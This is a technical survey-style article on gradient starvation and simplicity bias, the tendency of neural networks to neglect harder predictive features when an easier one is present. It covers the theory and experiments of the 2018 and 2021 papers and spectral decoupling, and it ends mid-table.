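# Gradient starvation and theories of why neural networks neglect harder features

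## What it means for one feature to suppress another

Gradient starvation occurs when a neural network learns one property of its inputs that predicts the right answer, and the training signal for other predictive properties then shrinks, so that the network learns them late, weakly or not at all. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling photographs of white swans from photographs of bears. Colour is enough to classify almost all the photographs except those of polar bears, while shape works for nearly all the photographs but is harder to compute from pixels.

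Feature suppression occurs when a network learns a predictive feature less, or later, because another predictive feature is present. A feature that takes just as long to learn on its own is hard to learn, not suppressed. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for one proposed cause of feature suppression. A related term, simplicity bias, is the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit simple functions of the input first, or only those, whatever the mechanism.

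In many cases the two features also differ in reliability. A core feature predicts the label wherever the model is used, while a shortcut predicts it only in data like the training set, as colour does where polar bears are rare. Many papers call a shortcut a "spurious feature", and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) treats the two terms as largely synonymous. Suppression matters because a model that has learned only the easy feature can score perfectly on data like its training set and fail once that feature no longer predicts the label. For example, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

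### One classifier and two features

Let the label y be +1 for a bear and −1 for a swan, and let each of two features, x₁ and x₂, suffice on its own to predict y. The simplest classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The number s is the logit, the raw output before the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns it into a probability that the picture shows a bear. Multiplying the logit by the label gives the logit margin, m = ys, which is positive when the classifier is right and large when it is right with confidence. (Other margins measure distance in the input or in a space of features.)

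Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. For two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.69 at m = 0 and 0.007 at m = 5, and it never quite reaches zero. Other loss functions have different tails, and suppression changes with them. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing its derivative with respect to every weight and moving each weight a small step in the downhill direction. For a single example, the downhill push on w₂ is

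1/(1 + e^m) × y x₂

The first factor, the residual, is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the logit, and it scales the gradient for every weight equally. The second factor depends on the feature. In a network with many layers, the second factor is more complicated, but the first is still the residual.

The residual depends only on the margin m, not on which feature produced it. It is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.007 at m = 5. If x₁ alone has carried an example to m = 5, that example's gradient on w₂ is about 75 times smaller than at the start of training, even if w₂ has not changed. The core of the explanation in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2021) is that examples the network already classifies correctly from one feature stop supplying gradient for the others.

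A simple example shows the difference between starvation and a weak signal. Suppose x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y on every example, so x₂ is just as reliable as x₁ but ten times smaller. If both weights start at zero and training takes very small steps, the weights grow in the ratio 10 to 1, and the features' contributions to the margin grow in the ratio 100 to 1. When the margin reaches 5, x₂ contributes 0.05 of it. Without x₁, the same amount of training would have produced a margin of 0.63 from x₂ alone. Suppression accounts for the drop from 0.63 to 0.05, while the weakness of x₂'s own signal explains why it would have reached only 0.63 rather than 5 by itself.

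An easy feature, or shortcut, can drive the residual towards zero on every example only if it always agrees with the label in training. If it agrees with probability ρ < 1, a classifier that uses only the shortcut does best with a margin of log(ρ/(1 − ρ)) where the shortcut is right and minus that where it is wrong, which leaves an average residual of 2ρ(1 − ρ). This is 0.095 for ρ = 0.95, about a fifth of its starting value, and 0.02 for ρ = 0.99. Half of this residual comes from the minority group, the few examples on which shortcut and label disagree. Experiments with a perfect shortcut therefore test something rather different from experiments with a nearly perfect one.

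### Delay, reduced share, absence

Papers that report suppression have often measured different degrees of it. The mildest is delay, in which the network learns the feature later than it would have without the competitor. Learning curves show this delay if they are measured on data in which the shortcut carries no information. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) counted the epochs (rounds of training) that a small network needed before its outputs reached a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature, which means agreement on 97.5% of examples. They compared this with the count at ρ = 0.5, where the shortcut is no better than chance. Without such a control run, a slow curve may show only that the feature is hard to learn. A curve that is still flat when training stops could mean either a long delay or permanent neglect.

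A feature has a reduced share when the network has learned it but gives it little weight in the output. To measure this, Shah and colleagues randomise one feature at test time by replacing its value in each input with the value from another randomly drawn example, leaving the rest of the input unchanged. The feature then carries no information about the label. If accuracy falls to 50% when they randomise the easy feature, and nothing changes when they randomise the hard one, the model relies on the easy feature alone. They also compare the logits, which can reveal a share too small to affect accuracy. In the calculation above, x₂ has a 1% share. Randomising it would shift a logit of size 5 by at most 0.1, which would flip no prediction and so leave accuracy unchanged.

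Absence means that the network does not represent the feature in any of its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. To test for absence, researchers usually freeze the trained network, record a hidden layer's activations on many inputs, and fit a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from those activations. If the probe succeeds, the feature is decodable. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, applied such probes to untrained image networks with random weights and found colour, shape and texture decodable well above chance. Because a probe can succeed even without training, its results on a trained network should be compared with those on the untrained network. They also found that when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training an image network called AlexNet left colour almost perfectly decodable but made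 shape less decodable in some layers than it had been before training.

Evidence for one degree does not carry over to another. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder pair, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. Both halves predicted the label perfectly in training. The authors then measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of top and bottom the model handled worst, and found 0%. On that evidence the bottom half had no share in the decision, and one might conclude that the network had never learned it. Yet a new linear classifier, fitted to the last convolutional layer on data in which the two halves varied independently, recovered the bottom half with high accuracy. (With photographs of cars and trucks in the bottom half, a much harder feature, it did less well.)

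The inference also fails in the other direction, because a network can use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects, and compared probes with patching, which swaps some of a network's activations for those from another input. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the prediction. A failed linear probe is even weaker evidence that information is absent, because the information may be encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes nonlinear probes that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear ones. A claim of absence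 is more convincing when nonlinear probes fail as well.

The amount of variance a feature explains inside a network is a poor guide to its share in the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report an easy linear feature and a hard nonlinear one through separate outputs. The network reported both without error on new data, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it, so learning order explains part of the imbalance. Another part comes from the hard feature itself, which a network can compute in several ways that spread its variance over more dimensions. Ranking features by variance would have made the hard feature look marginal, even though the network computed it perfectly.

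### Predictive power and ease

Two features can differ in how well they predict the label and in how readily a network learns them in training, and the examples so far have mostly held the first constant. Predictive power is the accuracy a classifier could reach using one feature alone. Ease of learning is harder to define, and the theories disagree about it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call these two properties predictivity and availability. They define availability by its effect, as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than we would expect from statistics alone.

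Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more predictive hard one. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried the easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried the hard feature, which requires the exclusive-or operation and so at least one hidden layer. They kept the hard feature's match with the label at 90% and varied the easy feature's. The network already relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time, so predictive power alone did not determine which feature the network used. When the network did not use the hard feature, probes could not reliably decode it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

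That network had only 256 training examples, which may have put the hard feature at a disadvantage. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression, where a complex feature takes longer to describe but shortens the description of the labels. This saving grows with the number of examples, while the length of the feature's description does not. Their theory therefore predicts that a learner moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once it has enough data, and networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark made this shift. A preference for the easy feature at one dataset size may not hold at another.

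### Two training regimes

Theories of suppression also depend on what they assume about the hidden layers. In the linearised regime, which very wide networks enter under one common way of scaling their weights, each weight moves so little that a first-order approximation around the initial weights θ₀ describes the output throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights and ∇f for the derivatives of the output with respect to them. The derivatives at θ₀ act as fixed features, and training changes only how much weight each receives. The network is then like the two-feature classifier but with far more features, each of which may be a complicated function of the input. The inner product of the derivatives for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel, and the regime is also called the neural tangent kernel regime or the "lazy" regime. It makes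 exact calculation possible, but Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that hidden activations hardly change in this regime and that the theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

In the feature-learning, or "rich", regime, the hidden layers change substantially. A network enters this regime when its initial outputs are small, because the weights then have to change more to fit the labels. Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with the lazy regime using one network of 200 hidden units and two settings of a number that multiplies its output. When the multiplier was 0.1, the weights grew and turned towards the directions that mattered for the task, but when it was 30, they barely moved, although the loss still fell. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that the two regimes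 are the ends of a single scale. A network of finite width can be anywhere on that scale, and a sharp break appears only in the limit of infinite width.

The choice of regime limits which degrees of suppression a theory can describe. If hidden activations stay at their initial values, a probe recovers roughly the same information after training as before, so suppression can only delay the learning of a feature or reduce its share of the output. If training changes the hidden units, a starved feature may never gain units that represent it, and training can erase information that the random weights carried. Hermann and Lampinen measured such a loss of shape information in AlexNet, and a linearised theory cannot describe it.

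## Brightened dogs and darkened cats: the first model of gradient starvation (2018)

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper that introduced the term "gradient starvation", Tachet des Combes and colleagues attribute the effect to how often features appear. They argue that a feature present in every example of a class lowers the loss before the network has learned a feature present in only a few. They support this with a theorem about a small network and an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs. The theorem explains more of the mechanism, although the experiment has the more dramatic result.

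### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose every photograph of a bear shows dark fur, a fraction p = 0.1 of them also show teeth, and no photograph of a swan shows either. The fur is feature x₁ and the teeth are feature x₂, each now a block of input coordinates rather than a single number. The paper calls the two features equally informative because either one proves that the photograph shows a bear, but they differ in predictive power. With as many swans as bears, a classifier that used only the teeth would miss nine bears in ten and reach 55% accuracy. The theorem concerns a test photograph that shows teeth but no fur, a combination that never occurs in training.

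The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Take a single unit that responds to bears. Let r₁ and r₂ be its responses to the two features, and z the weight that carries its output to the logit. A photograph with both features then has the logit z(r₁ + r₂), and one with fur alone has zr₁. Under cross-entropy loss and very small gradient steps, the responses grow at these rates:

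r₁′ = p · z/(1 + e^(z(r₁ + r₂))) + (1 − p) · z/(1 + e^(zr₁))

r₂′ = p · z/(1 + e^(z(r₁ + r₂)))

Each fraction is the residual for one kind of photograph, multiplied by z. Photographs with fur alone raise only r₁. Photographs with both features raise r₁ and r₂ equally, but the exponent in the denominator of their fraction includes r₁. The response to fur can therefore shrink the gradient for teeth even if the unit barely responds to teeth yet.

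The bound on r₂ follows in two steps. Write q for the fraction z/(1 + e^(z(r₁ + r₂))). Since r₂ is positive, the other fraction is at least as large as q, so r₁ grows at a rate of at least pq + (1 − p)q = q, while r₂ grows at exactly pq. Therefore r₂ never exceeds p times r₁, provided that it starts out that way. Now stop training when the network gives every bear photograph a probability of at least 1 − δ of being a bear. The photographs with fur alone get there last, when zr₁ = log((1 − δ)/δ), and at that moment zr₂ is at most p times as large. A photograph with teeth alone therefore gets a probability of at most

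1/(1 + exp(−p log((1 − δ)/δ)))

Expressed as odds, the formula means that the odds on teeth alone are at most the odds on fur alone raised to the power p. With p = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the network gives odds of 9,999 to 1 on fur and at most 2.5 to 1 on teeth, a probability of at most 72%. The paper tabulates the bound for several frequencies, and an entry of 50% would mean that the network had learned nothing about the rare feature.

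| Confidence when training stops | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 51% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 86% | 72% | 52% |

Most of this loss comes from suppression by the fur, though rare features also take longer to learn. The paper does not run the comparison that would separate the two effects, but its equations allow it. If z is held at 1, both responses start at zero, and training runs with p = 0.1 until δ = 0.0001, the network's confidence in teeth alone is about 66%, somewhat under the bound. If the fur is deleted from every photograph and training lasts the same length of time, the second equation becomes r₂′ = p/(1 + e^(r₂)), and the confidence reaches 99.9%. In logits, rarity alone lowers the response from 9.2 to about 7.0, and the presence of the fur lowers it from 7.0 to 0.7.

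The theorem still shows only a delay in learning the rare feature. The bound tends to 1 as δ shrinks, so it rules out confidence at a given stopping point but not permanently. In the growth equation, r₂′ is always positive because cross-entropy always supplies some gradient, though learning does stop under the hinge loss, which the paper also solves. With cross-entropy, the model's hidden unit responds to the rare feature from the start, and more strongly as training continues. The statement in the paper's discussion that rare features "will not be learnt during training" is therefore stronger than what the theorem proves.

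But the delay can be so long that the distinction hardly matters in practice. For the bound to reach 99% at p = 0.1, δ must fall to about 10⁻²⁰, which corresponds to a logit of 46 on the common feature. For a class with a single input of length 1, the paper proves that the logit grows no faster than about twice the logarithm of training time. Reaching a logit of 46 therefore takes at least ten billion units of time, compared with a minimum of about a hundred for δ = 0.0001.

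### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that two inputs from the same class have a positive inner product, and that two inputs from different classes have an inner product of zero or less. It also assumes that, at the random initial weights, each hidden unit already responds to every input of one class and to none of the other, and has an outgoing weight of the right sign. Under these assumptions, each unit keeps responding to the same class throughout training, so the network learns each class independently. Both layers train, and the weights can grow far from small initial values, so this is not the linearised regime. But because no ReLU switches on or off for any training example, the analysis cannot explain how a hard nonlinear feature gets, or fails to get, units of its own.

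The result also requires r₂ to start at no more than p times r₁, which favours the common feature from the beginning. The authors concede that this is partly unfair and prove a version without this condition, which adds a term for the rare feature's head start. If both responses start at 0.1 and z equals r₁ when training stops, the bound rises from 72% to about 77%, so the conclusion still holds. The restriction to one or two distinct inputs per class is more serious, and the authors call it extremely simplifying.

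The equations also give both features the same length. If x₁ had length k instead of 1, the unit's response to it would start growing k² times as fast, so a feature about 3.2 times as long would have the same early advantage as one that occurs ten times as often. An experiment on the effect of frequency therefore has to hold length constant.

### The photographs

The paper's experiment does not hold strength constant. The authors compressed the pixel values in a public set of 12,500 cat and 12,500 dog photographs, to between 0 and 127 for cats and between 128 and 255 for dogs. They then trained an image network similar to VGG16 without regularisation. It correctly classified all the modified training and test images, but only 43.2% of the unmodified test images, which is worse than guessing. The paper concludes that the network used only brightness, because whiskers and animal shapes occur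 far less often than light intensity.

Frequency probably does not explain why the network relies on brightness. Many of the photographs may lack visible whiskers, but nearly all of them show the shape of a cat or a dog. Brightness is a stronger signal. After the rescaling, any single pixel is enough to determine the label, and a network that simply adds up pixels counts the same signal thousands of times. The rescaling also helps the data meet the theorem's first condition. Once the midpoint of the scale is subtracted, every dog pixel is positive and every cat pixel is negative, so inner products are positive within a class and negative between classes, which is not true of ordinary photographs.

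The score of 43.2% is also hard to interpret. The network had never seen a picture that mixed dark and bright pixels, and every training image had half the normal contrast, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar input. A rule based only on brightness should have done better than chance. When *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) sorted photographs from the same collection by the colour of the animal, bright dogs and dark cats outnumbered dark dogs and bright cats by 10,047 to 6,738. The experiment shows that the animal features had little useful influence on the output. But no one fitted a probe to the hidden layers, so it is unknown whether those features were still decodable, as the neglected feature was in the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues.

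Later experiments with natural fur colour avoid the artificial contrast and show weaker suppression. *Learning Not to Learn* trained an 18-layer image network, ResNet-18, on only bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats, where it scored 75.0%. A rule based on fur colour alone would have scored close to zero on this reversed set, so the network must have used other features. But its weights came from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes thousands of dogs, so it may have already learned animal shapes there.

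*Network Randomization* (2019) repeated the split without that advantage. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 95.0% on the training photographs and 40.3% on the reversed set. The paper also trained the same architecture on the photographs after passing them through a randomly redrawn filter, which changes colours and textures but largely preserves shapes. That network scored 84.4% on the reversed set. This is better evidence of suppression than the 2018 experiment gives, because it shows that the neglected features were learnable from the same photographs.

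*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) trained ResNet-18 from scratch on sets of 2,469 photographs of dogs and cats, varying how closely fur colour followed the class. When colour and class were unrelated, the network scored 85.9% on held-out images covering all four combinations of animal and colour. It scored 62.7% when every training dog was light and every training cat dark, and 61.2% with the colours reversed. If these last two networks had used only fur colour, they would have given opposite answers on every test image, and their accuracies would have added up to 100% whatever the mix of images. The accuracies add up to 123.9%, so the networks had learned something about the animals even when colour perfectly predicted the class in training.

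When 10% of the dogs were dark and 10% of the cats were light, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 80.0%. The residual argument predicts such a recovery, because a shortcut that is right 90% of the time leaves over a third of the starting residual. The recovery does not prove the argument, because the exceptions also make fur colour a worse predictor, so any reasonable learning method would rely on it less.

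### Frequency on its own

None of these photograph experiments varied how often a feature occurs while keeping its strength fixed. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) did this with synthetic inputs. Its datasets contained two easy features, which a linear function can extract, and two hard ones, which require adding bits modulo 2. Within each pair, one feature was common and the other rare; the rare easy feature was absent from 90% of the examples. The rare feature tended to explain less of the variance in the last hidden layer than the common one, though variance is a poor measure of how much a feature contributes to the output. The paper attributes the difference to common features receiving more gradient updates, which would happen even if the features did not compete.

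*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) shows that a network may never learn a rare feature, whereas the 2018 model predicts only a delay. In the later model, each example consists of patches that combine noise with a feature, and different types of example carry different features. An example with a rare feature has no common feature that could classify it, but the network can memorise its noise. The paper proves that when a feature is rare enough, a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent learns only the frequent features and fits the remaining examples through their noise. The training loss can then fall without the network ever learning the rare feature, which cannot happen in the 2018 model because it has no noise to memorise.

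Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that starvation might help to explain why networks generalise at all, since a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the peculiarities of individual examples. Starvation does harm when a rare but informative feature appears on its own in new data.

The term has since taken on other meanings. *TIDE* (2026) applies it to language models, which store a list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding, for each token (a word or piece of a word). An embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the current batch of text, and the paper estimates that the rarest tokens receive about a millionth of the gradient signal that the most common ones do. Rarity alone causes this, without another feature having to lower the loss. *Gradient Starvation* (2021) kept the competition between features but defined it by their strength instead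 of their frequency.

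## A very wide network trained with cross-entropy: the 2021 theory of gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* for the linearised regime, where the trained solution can be calculated. They used the theory to derive a remedy, a penalty on large logits, which most of their experiments test.

### Features, strengths and responses

The matrix M has one row for each of the n training examples. Each row contains the derivatives of that example's logit with respect to every weight at the start of training, multiplied by the example's label. If θ is the change in the weights since the start, and logits are measured from their initial values, then the vector of all the examples' margins is m = Mθ.

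A singular value decomposition factors this matrix as M = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the paper calls each of them a feature. The diagonal matrix S holds the strength sⱼ of each feature. The entry uᵢⱼ of U gives the amount of feature j in example i, and it is positive if the feature points to the correct label there. The network's response to feature j adds up the margins, weighted by these amounts:

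zⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼmᵢ

A very wide network normally has as many independent features as training examples. The sum can then be inverted to give mᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼzⱼ, so each response determines how much its feature contributes to the margins.

Features in this sense need not match properties such as colour and shape. The columns of U are perpendicular, so two features cannot both indicate the correct label on every example. In the earlier example, a classifier with two weights receives x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y. Multiplying each input by its label makes every row of M equal to (1, 0.1), so the decomposition finds a single feature that combines x₁ and x₂. The theory therefore does not count the fall in x₂'s contribution from 0.63 to 0.05 as one feature starving another, even though x₂ is clearly suppressed.

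The definition of starvation refers to the minimum of a penalised loss:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The second term, weight decay, penalizes large changes in the weights. Without it, the loss would have no minimum at finite weights when the network can classify every example correctly, because larger weights would always lower the loss further. Feature i starves feature j if zⱼ*, the response to feature j at the minimum, falls as sᵢ² rises.

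### One number per example

Cross-entropy makes the minimum hard to find directly, so the paper introduces a number αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example and uses the inequality

log(1 + e^(−m)) ≥ H(α) − αm, where H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α)

For a fixed α, the right-hand side is a straight line in m that touches the loss curve at a single point, where α equals the residual, 1/(1 + e^m). Maximizing the right-hand side over α gives the loss exactly, and at the optimum each αᵢ is the residual of example i.

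With the α's held fixed, the objective is linear in θ apart from the penalty, and its minimum is θ* = (1/λ)Mᵀα. The learned weights are a sum of the examples' rows, each multiplied by its residual. Substituting this back leaves a problem in the α's alone, and gradient ascent on that problem (leaving out the learning rate) gives

αᵢ′ = log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) − (1/λ) Σₖ Kᵢₖαₖ, where K = US²Uᵀ

When the α's stop changing, the logarithm equals the margin mᵢ. Example i's margin is therefore a sum over all the examples, with example k contributing its residual times Kᵢₖ/λ. Here Kᵢₖ = Σⱼ sⱼ²uᵢⱼuₖⱼ, which is large when both examples contain the same strong feature with the same sign. The theory thus couples the examples, since what the network learns from one raises the margin of another that shares a feature with it.

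According to the paper, gradient ascent on the α's and gradient descent on the weights share only their end points, so these equations do not describe how the weights move in training. The theory can predict how large a share a feature has in the final output, but not when the network learns it. The paper's concluding remark that starvation "could slow down the learning of certain features" therefore goes further than its theorem. The 2018 model, by contrast, did follow the gradients over time.

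### From no coupling to a little

Each example's α is independent of the others in two cases. The first is when all features have the same strength s, because K = s²UUᵀ is then s² times the identity matrix. The second is when each feature occurs in only one example. To get a formula, the paper replaces log(1 − α) with −α, which is accurate when residuals are small. Each residual is then W(a)/a, where a = 1 + s²/λ and W(a) is the Lambert function, the number that satisfies We^W = a. With one feature per example, the response is s²W(a)/(s² + λ), which grows very slowly. Raising s²/λ from 100 to 10,000 increases it only from 3.4 to 7.2.

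Starvation appears when a little coupling enters the second situation. The paper uses two examples and two features, with a small number ε for the overlap:

| | Feature 1 (strong) | Feature 2 (weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − ε²) | −ε |
| Example 2 | ε | √(1 − ε²) |

Example 2 is the main source of gradient for feature 2, but it also contains a little of feature 1. The off-diagonal entry of K is ε√(1 − ε²)(s₁² − s₂²), so the coupling disappears if the strengths are equal. If s₁² > s₂², z₂* falls as s₁² rises (Theorem 2 of the paper). A stronger feature 1 raises the margin of example 2 by itself, which shrinks the residual that feature 2 depends on.

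A second effect works in the opposite direction. Example 1 contains feature 2 with the wrong sign, so it pushes down the response to that feature. Strengthening feature 1 shrinks this example's residual too, which weakens the push. According to the formula in the proof, strengthening feature 1 lowers z₂* only if feature 1 is already the stronger of the two, and raises it if feature 1 is weaker.

The theorem gives the direction of the change and not its size. For a sense of the size, take the example in the paper's appendix, where the overlap is large (ε = 0.6) and s₂ = 2. Solving the equations without the small-residual approximation, for λ = 1, gives these responses:

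| Strength of feature 1 | 0 (no feature 1) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to feature 1 | – | 1.46 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Response to feature 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Tripling the strength of feature 1 reduces the network's response to feature 2 by about a quarter, which counts as starvation under the paper's definition. But the network responds to feature 2 about as much at s₁ = 2 as it does when feature 1 is absent, so the definition and the usual test of suppression, which compares training with and without the competing feature, can give different results. The response to feature 2 approaches zero only as s₁ grows without limit.

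The paper argues that the same reasoning extends to many features taken in pairs, but the proof covers only this two-by-two case, to first order in ε. In a real dataset, a strong feature may overlap with thousands of weaker ones, and some of these overlaps may help a given weak feature while others hurt it. The theorem does not establish their combined effect.

### A penalty that removes the coupling

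If differences in strength cause the coupling, a penalty that cancels them should prevent starvation. The paper's proposal, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the squared logits:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σᵢ mᵢ²

(The square of an example's margin is the square of its logit, since labels are ±1.) Repeating the derivation gives θ* = (1/λ)VS⁻²VᵀMᵀα. The extra factor S⁻² meets the S² in the coupling matrix, which becomes US²S⁻²Uᵀ = UUᵀ, the identity. What remains is

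αᵢ′ = log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) − αᵢ/λ

No example now depends on any other, and the equation is the same for every example, so all of them end with the same margin, whatever the strengths. In the two-example case with λ = 1, the responses are 0.56 and 0.08 whether s₁ is 2, 4 or 6. These levels are not comparable with those in the table, because λ weights a different quantity. The cancellation relies on having as many independent features as examples. In a small linear classifier with many examples, UUᵀ is not the identity, so some coupling remains.

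Weight decay favours strong features because the weights need to move less to produce a response to them. A response zⱼ requires the weights to move a distance zⱼ/sⱼ, which adds zⱼ²/sⱼ² to the weight-decay penalty. For the same response, the penalty is a hundred times larger if the feature is ten times weaker. The logit penalty is zⱼ² regardless of the feature's strength. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the same two penalties for linear classifiers on centred data. They show that spectral decoupling is equivalent in that setting to ordinary weight decay after whitening, a transformation that gives every direction in the data equal variance.

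Starvation, as the paper defines it, thus depends on both weight decay and shrinking residuals. Weight decay alone would not produce it, because under squared error the same penalty would leave each response independent of the other features' strengths. A preference for strong features can, however, arise without explicit weight decay. When the data are separable and there is no penalty, gradient descent on a linear classifier heads towards the solution with the largest margin for a given size of weights, and Holstege and colleagues show that this solution also favours strong directions. The theory may therefore hold for long training without weight decay, but it does not cover training that stops early.

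### Two moons

The paper's opening experiment uses points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. In the first version, no straight line separates the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that depends on both coordinates. In the second, the points are shifted slightly so that a vertical line separates the classes with a gap of 0.1. The network then learns a nearly straight boundary and ignores the vertical coordinate, although the boundary passes very close to some points. The logit penalty restored the curved boundary, but weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, longer training and a different optimiser did not.

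The shift makes the vertical coordinate unnecessary for classifying the training points, so almost any theory of simplicity bias is consistent with the network neglecting it. Fewer theories fit the effect of the penalty. A straight boundary gives large logits to points far from it and small logits to points near it. The penalty increases the loss for large logits, so the network can lower its total loss by using the vertical coordinate to even them out, as the equal-margin solution predicts.

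The 2021 paper also measures how far an attacker must alter a photograph to change the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty barely changed accuracy on unaltered test images, which was 92.9% with it and 92.8% without it. On images with small adversarial changes, the penalty raised accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%. This is consistent with a decision boundary further from the data, but it does not show which features the network gained. λ was also chosen using the average of accuracy on the clean and altered images, so the attack influenced its value.

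### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST gives each feature a name. The network must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, which limits a classifier based on shape to 75%. Each digit is red or green. The colour agrees with the label with probability ρ = 0.9 in one part of the training data and ρ = 0.8 in the other, but only 0.1 in the test data. The authors pooled the two training parts and compared several methods over ten runs:

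| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on greyscale digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation trains a network to use features whose relation to the label is stable across environments, so it requires information about which part of the training data each image came from. Spectral decoupling performed equally well without that information.

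The 23.7% score from ordinary training is weak evidence that colour suppressed shape through gradient starvation, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. Colour is right at least 80% of the time, and shape only 75%. A classifier that had learned both features perfectly, and weighted them by their reliability in training, would follow colour whenever the two disagreed. It would score about 10% on the test data.

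A further test removed the digit from each test image, leaving only the misleading colour. The ordinary network and the penalised one both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to predict the label from colour. The network trained by invariant risk minimisation scored 49.6%, which is close to guessing. But the ordinary network was completely confident, with an entropy of 0.00, while the penalised network's entropy was 0.41. When the digit was present, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the penalised network 67.2%. The penalised network still used colour, but the penalty had reduced colour's share of the logit enough for shape to outweigh it.

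That matches the theory's aim of letting weak features contribute, but not the optimum it predicts. If every training example had the same positive margin, the network would fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The penalised network reached only 70.0% accuracy on its training data, less than a rule based on colour alone would score, so it was evidently far from that optimum.

Tuning also helped. The authors chose the settings for every method in the comparison with access to the test environment, as the task's design assumes. For spectral decoupling, they settled on a penalty weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵, switched on only at step 450. They warn that the results show control over which features a network learns, not what to expect when the test distribution is unknown. They add that ordinary overfitting also begins at step 450, so it might be possible to find the setting without the test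 data.

### CelebA and the choice of settings

The largest experiment trained a 50-layer image network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training images show blond men, so the network can use gender as a shortcut. Ordinary training reached 94.61% accuracy on average but 40.35% on the worst group. With the penalty, average accuracy fell to 91.64% and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.24%. Group DRO, which uses the gender labels in training to concentrate on the worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.78%.

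Instead of the simple penalty, this experiment used a penalty on each logit's squared distance from a target, with a separate target and a separate λ for each of the two classes. The four values were those that gave the best worst-group performance, so selecting them required knowing the groups. The class-specific values were introduced partly because dark hair was almost six times as common as blond hair. Since the worst group belongs to the rarer class, some of the gain may come from correcting this imbalance rather than from decoupling the features.

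Like the other experiments, this one trained the hidden layers in the ordinary feature-learning regime. The paper presents this as evidence that its results extend beyond the linearised theory. The experiment does show that the penalty can be useful in that regime. But when the hidden layers change, so do the matrix M and its singular directions. The penalty may then work by altering which features the hidden layers form, a process the theory leaves out.

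### Later tests

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods using the same network and the same tuning procedure for each dataset. They had noticed that the original CelebA comparison set a 50-layer network trained with spectral decoupling against an 18-layer network trained with a rival method. Their measure was the average of the accuracies on the separate groups:

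| Dataset | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
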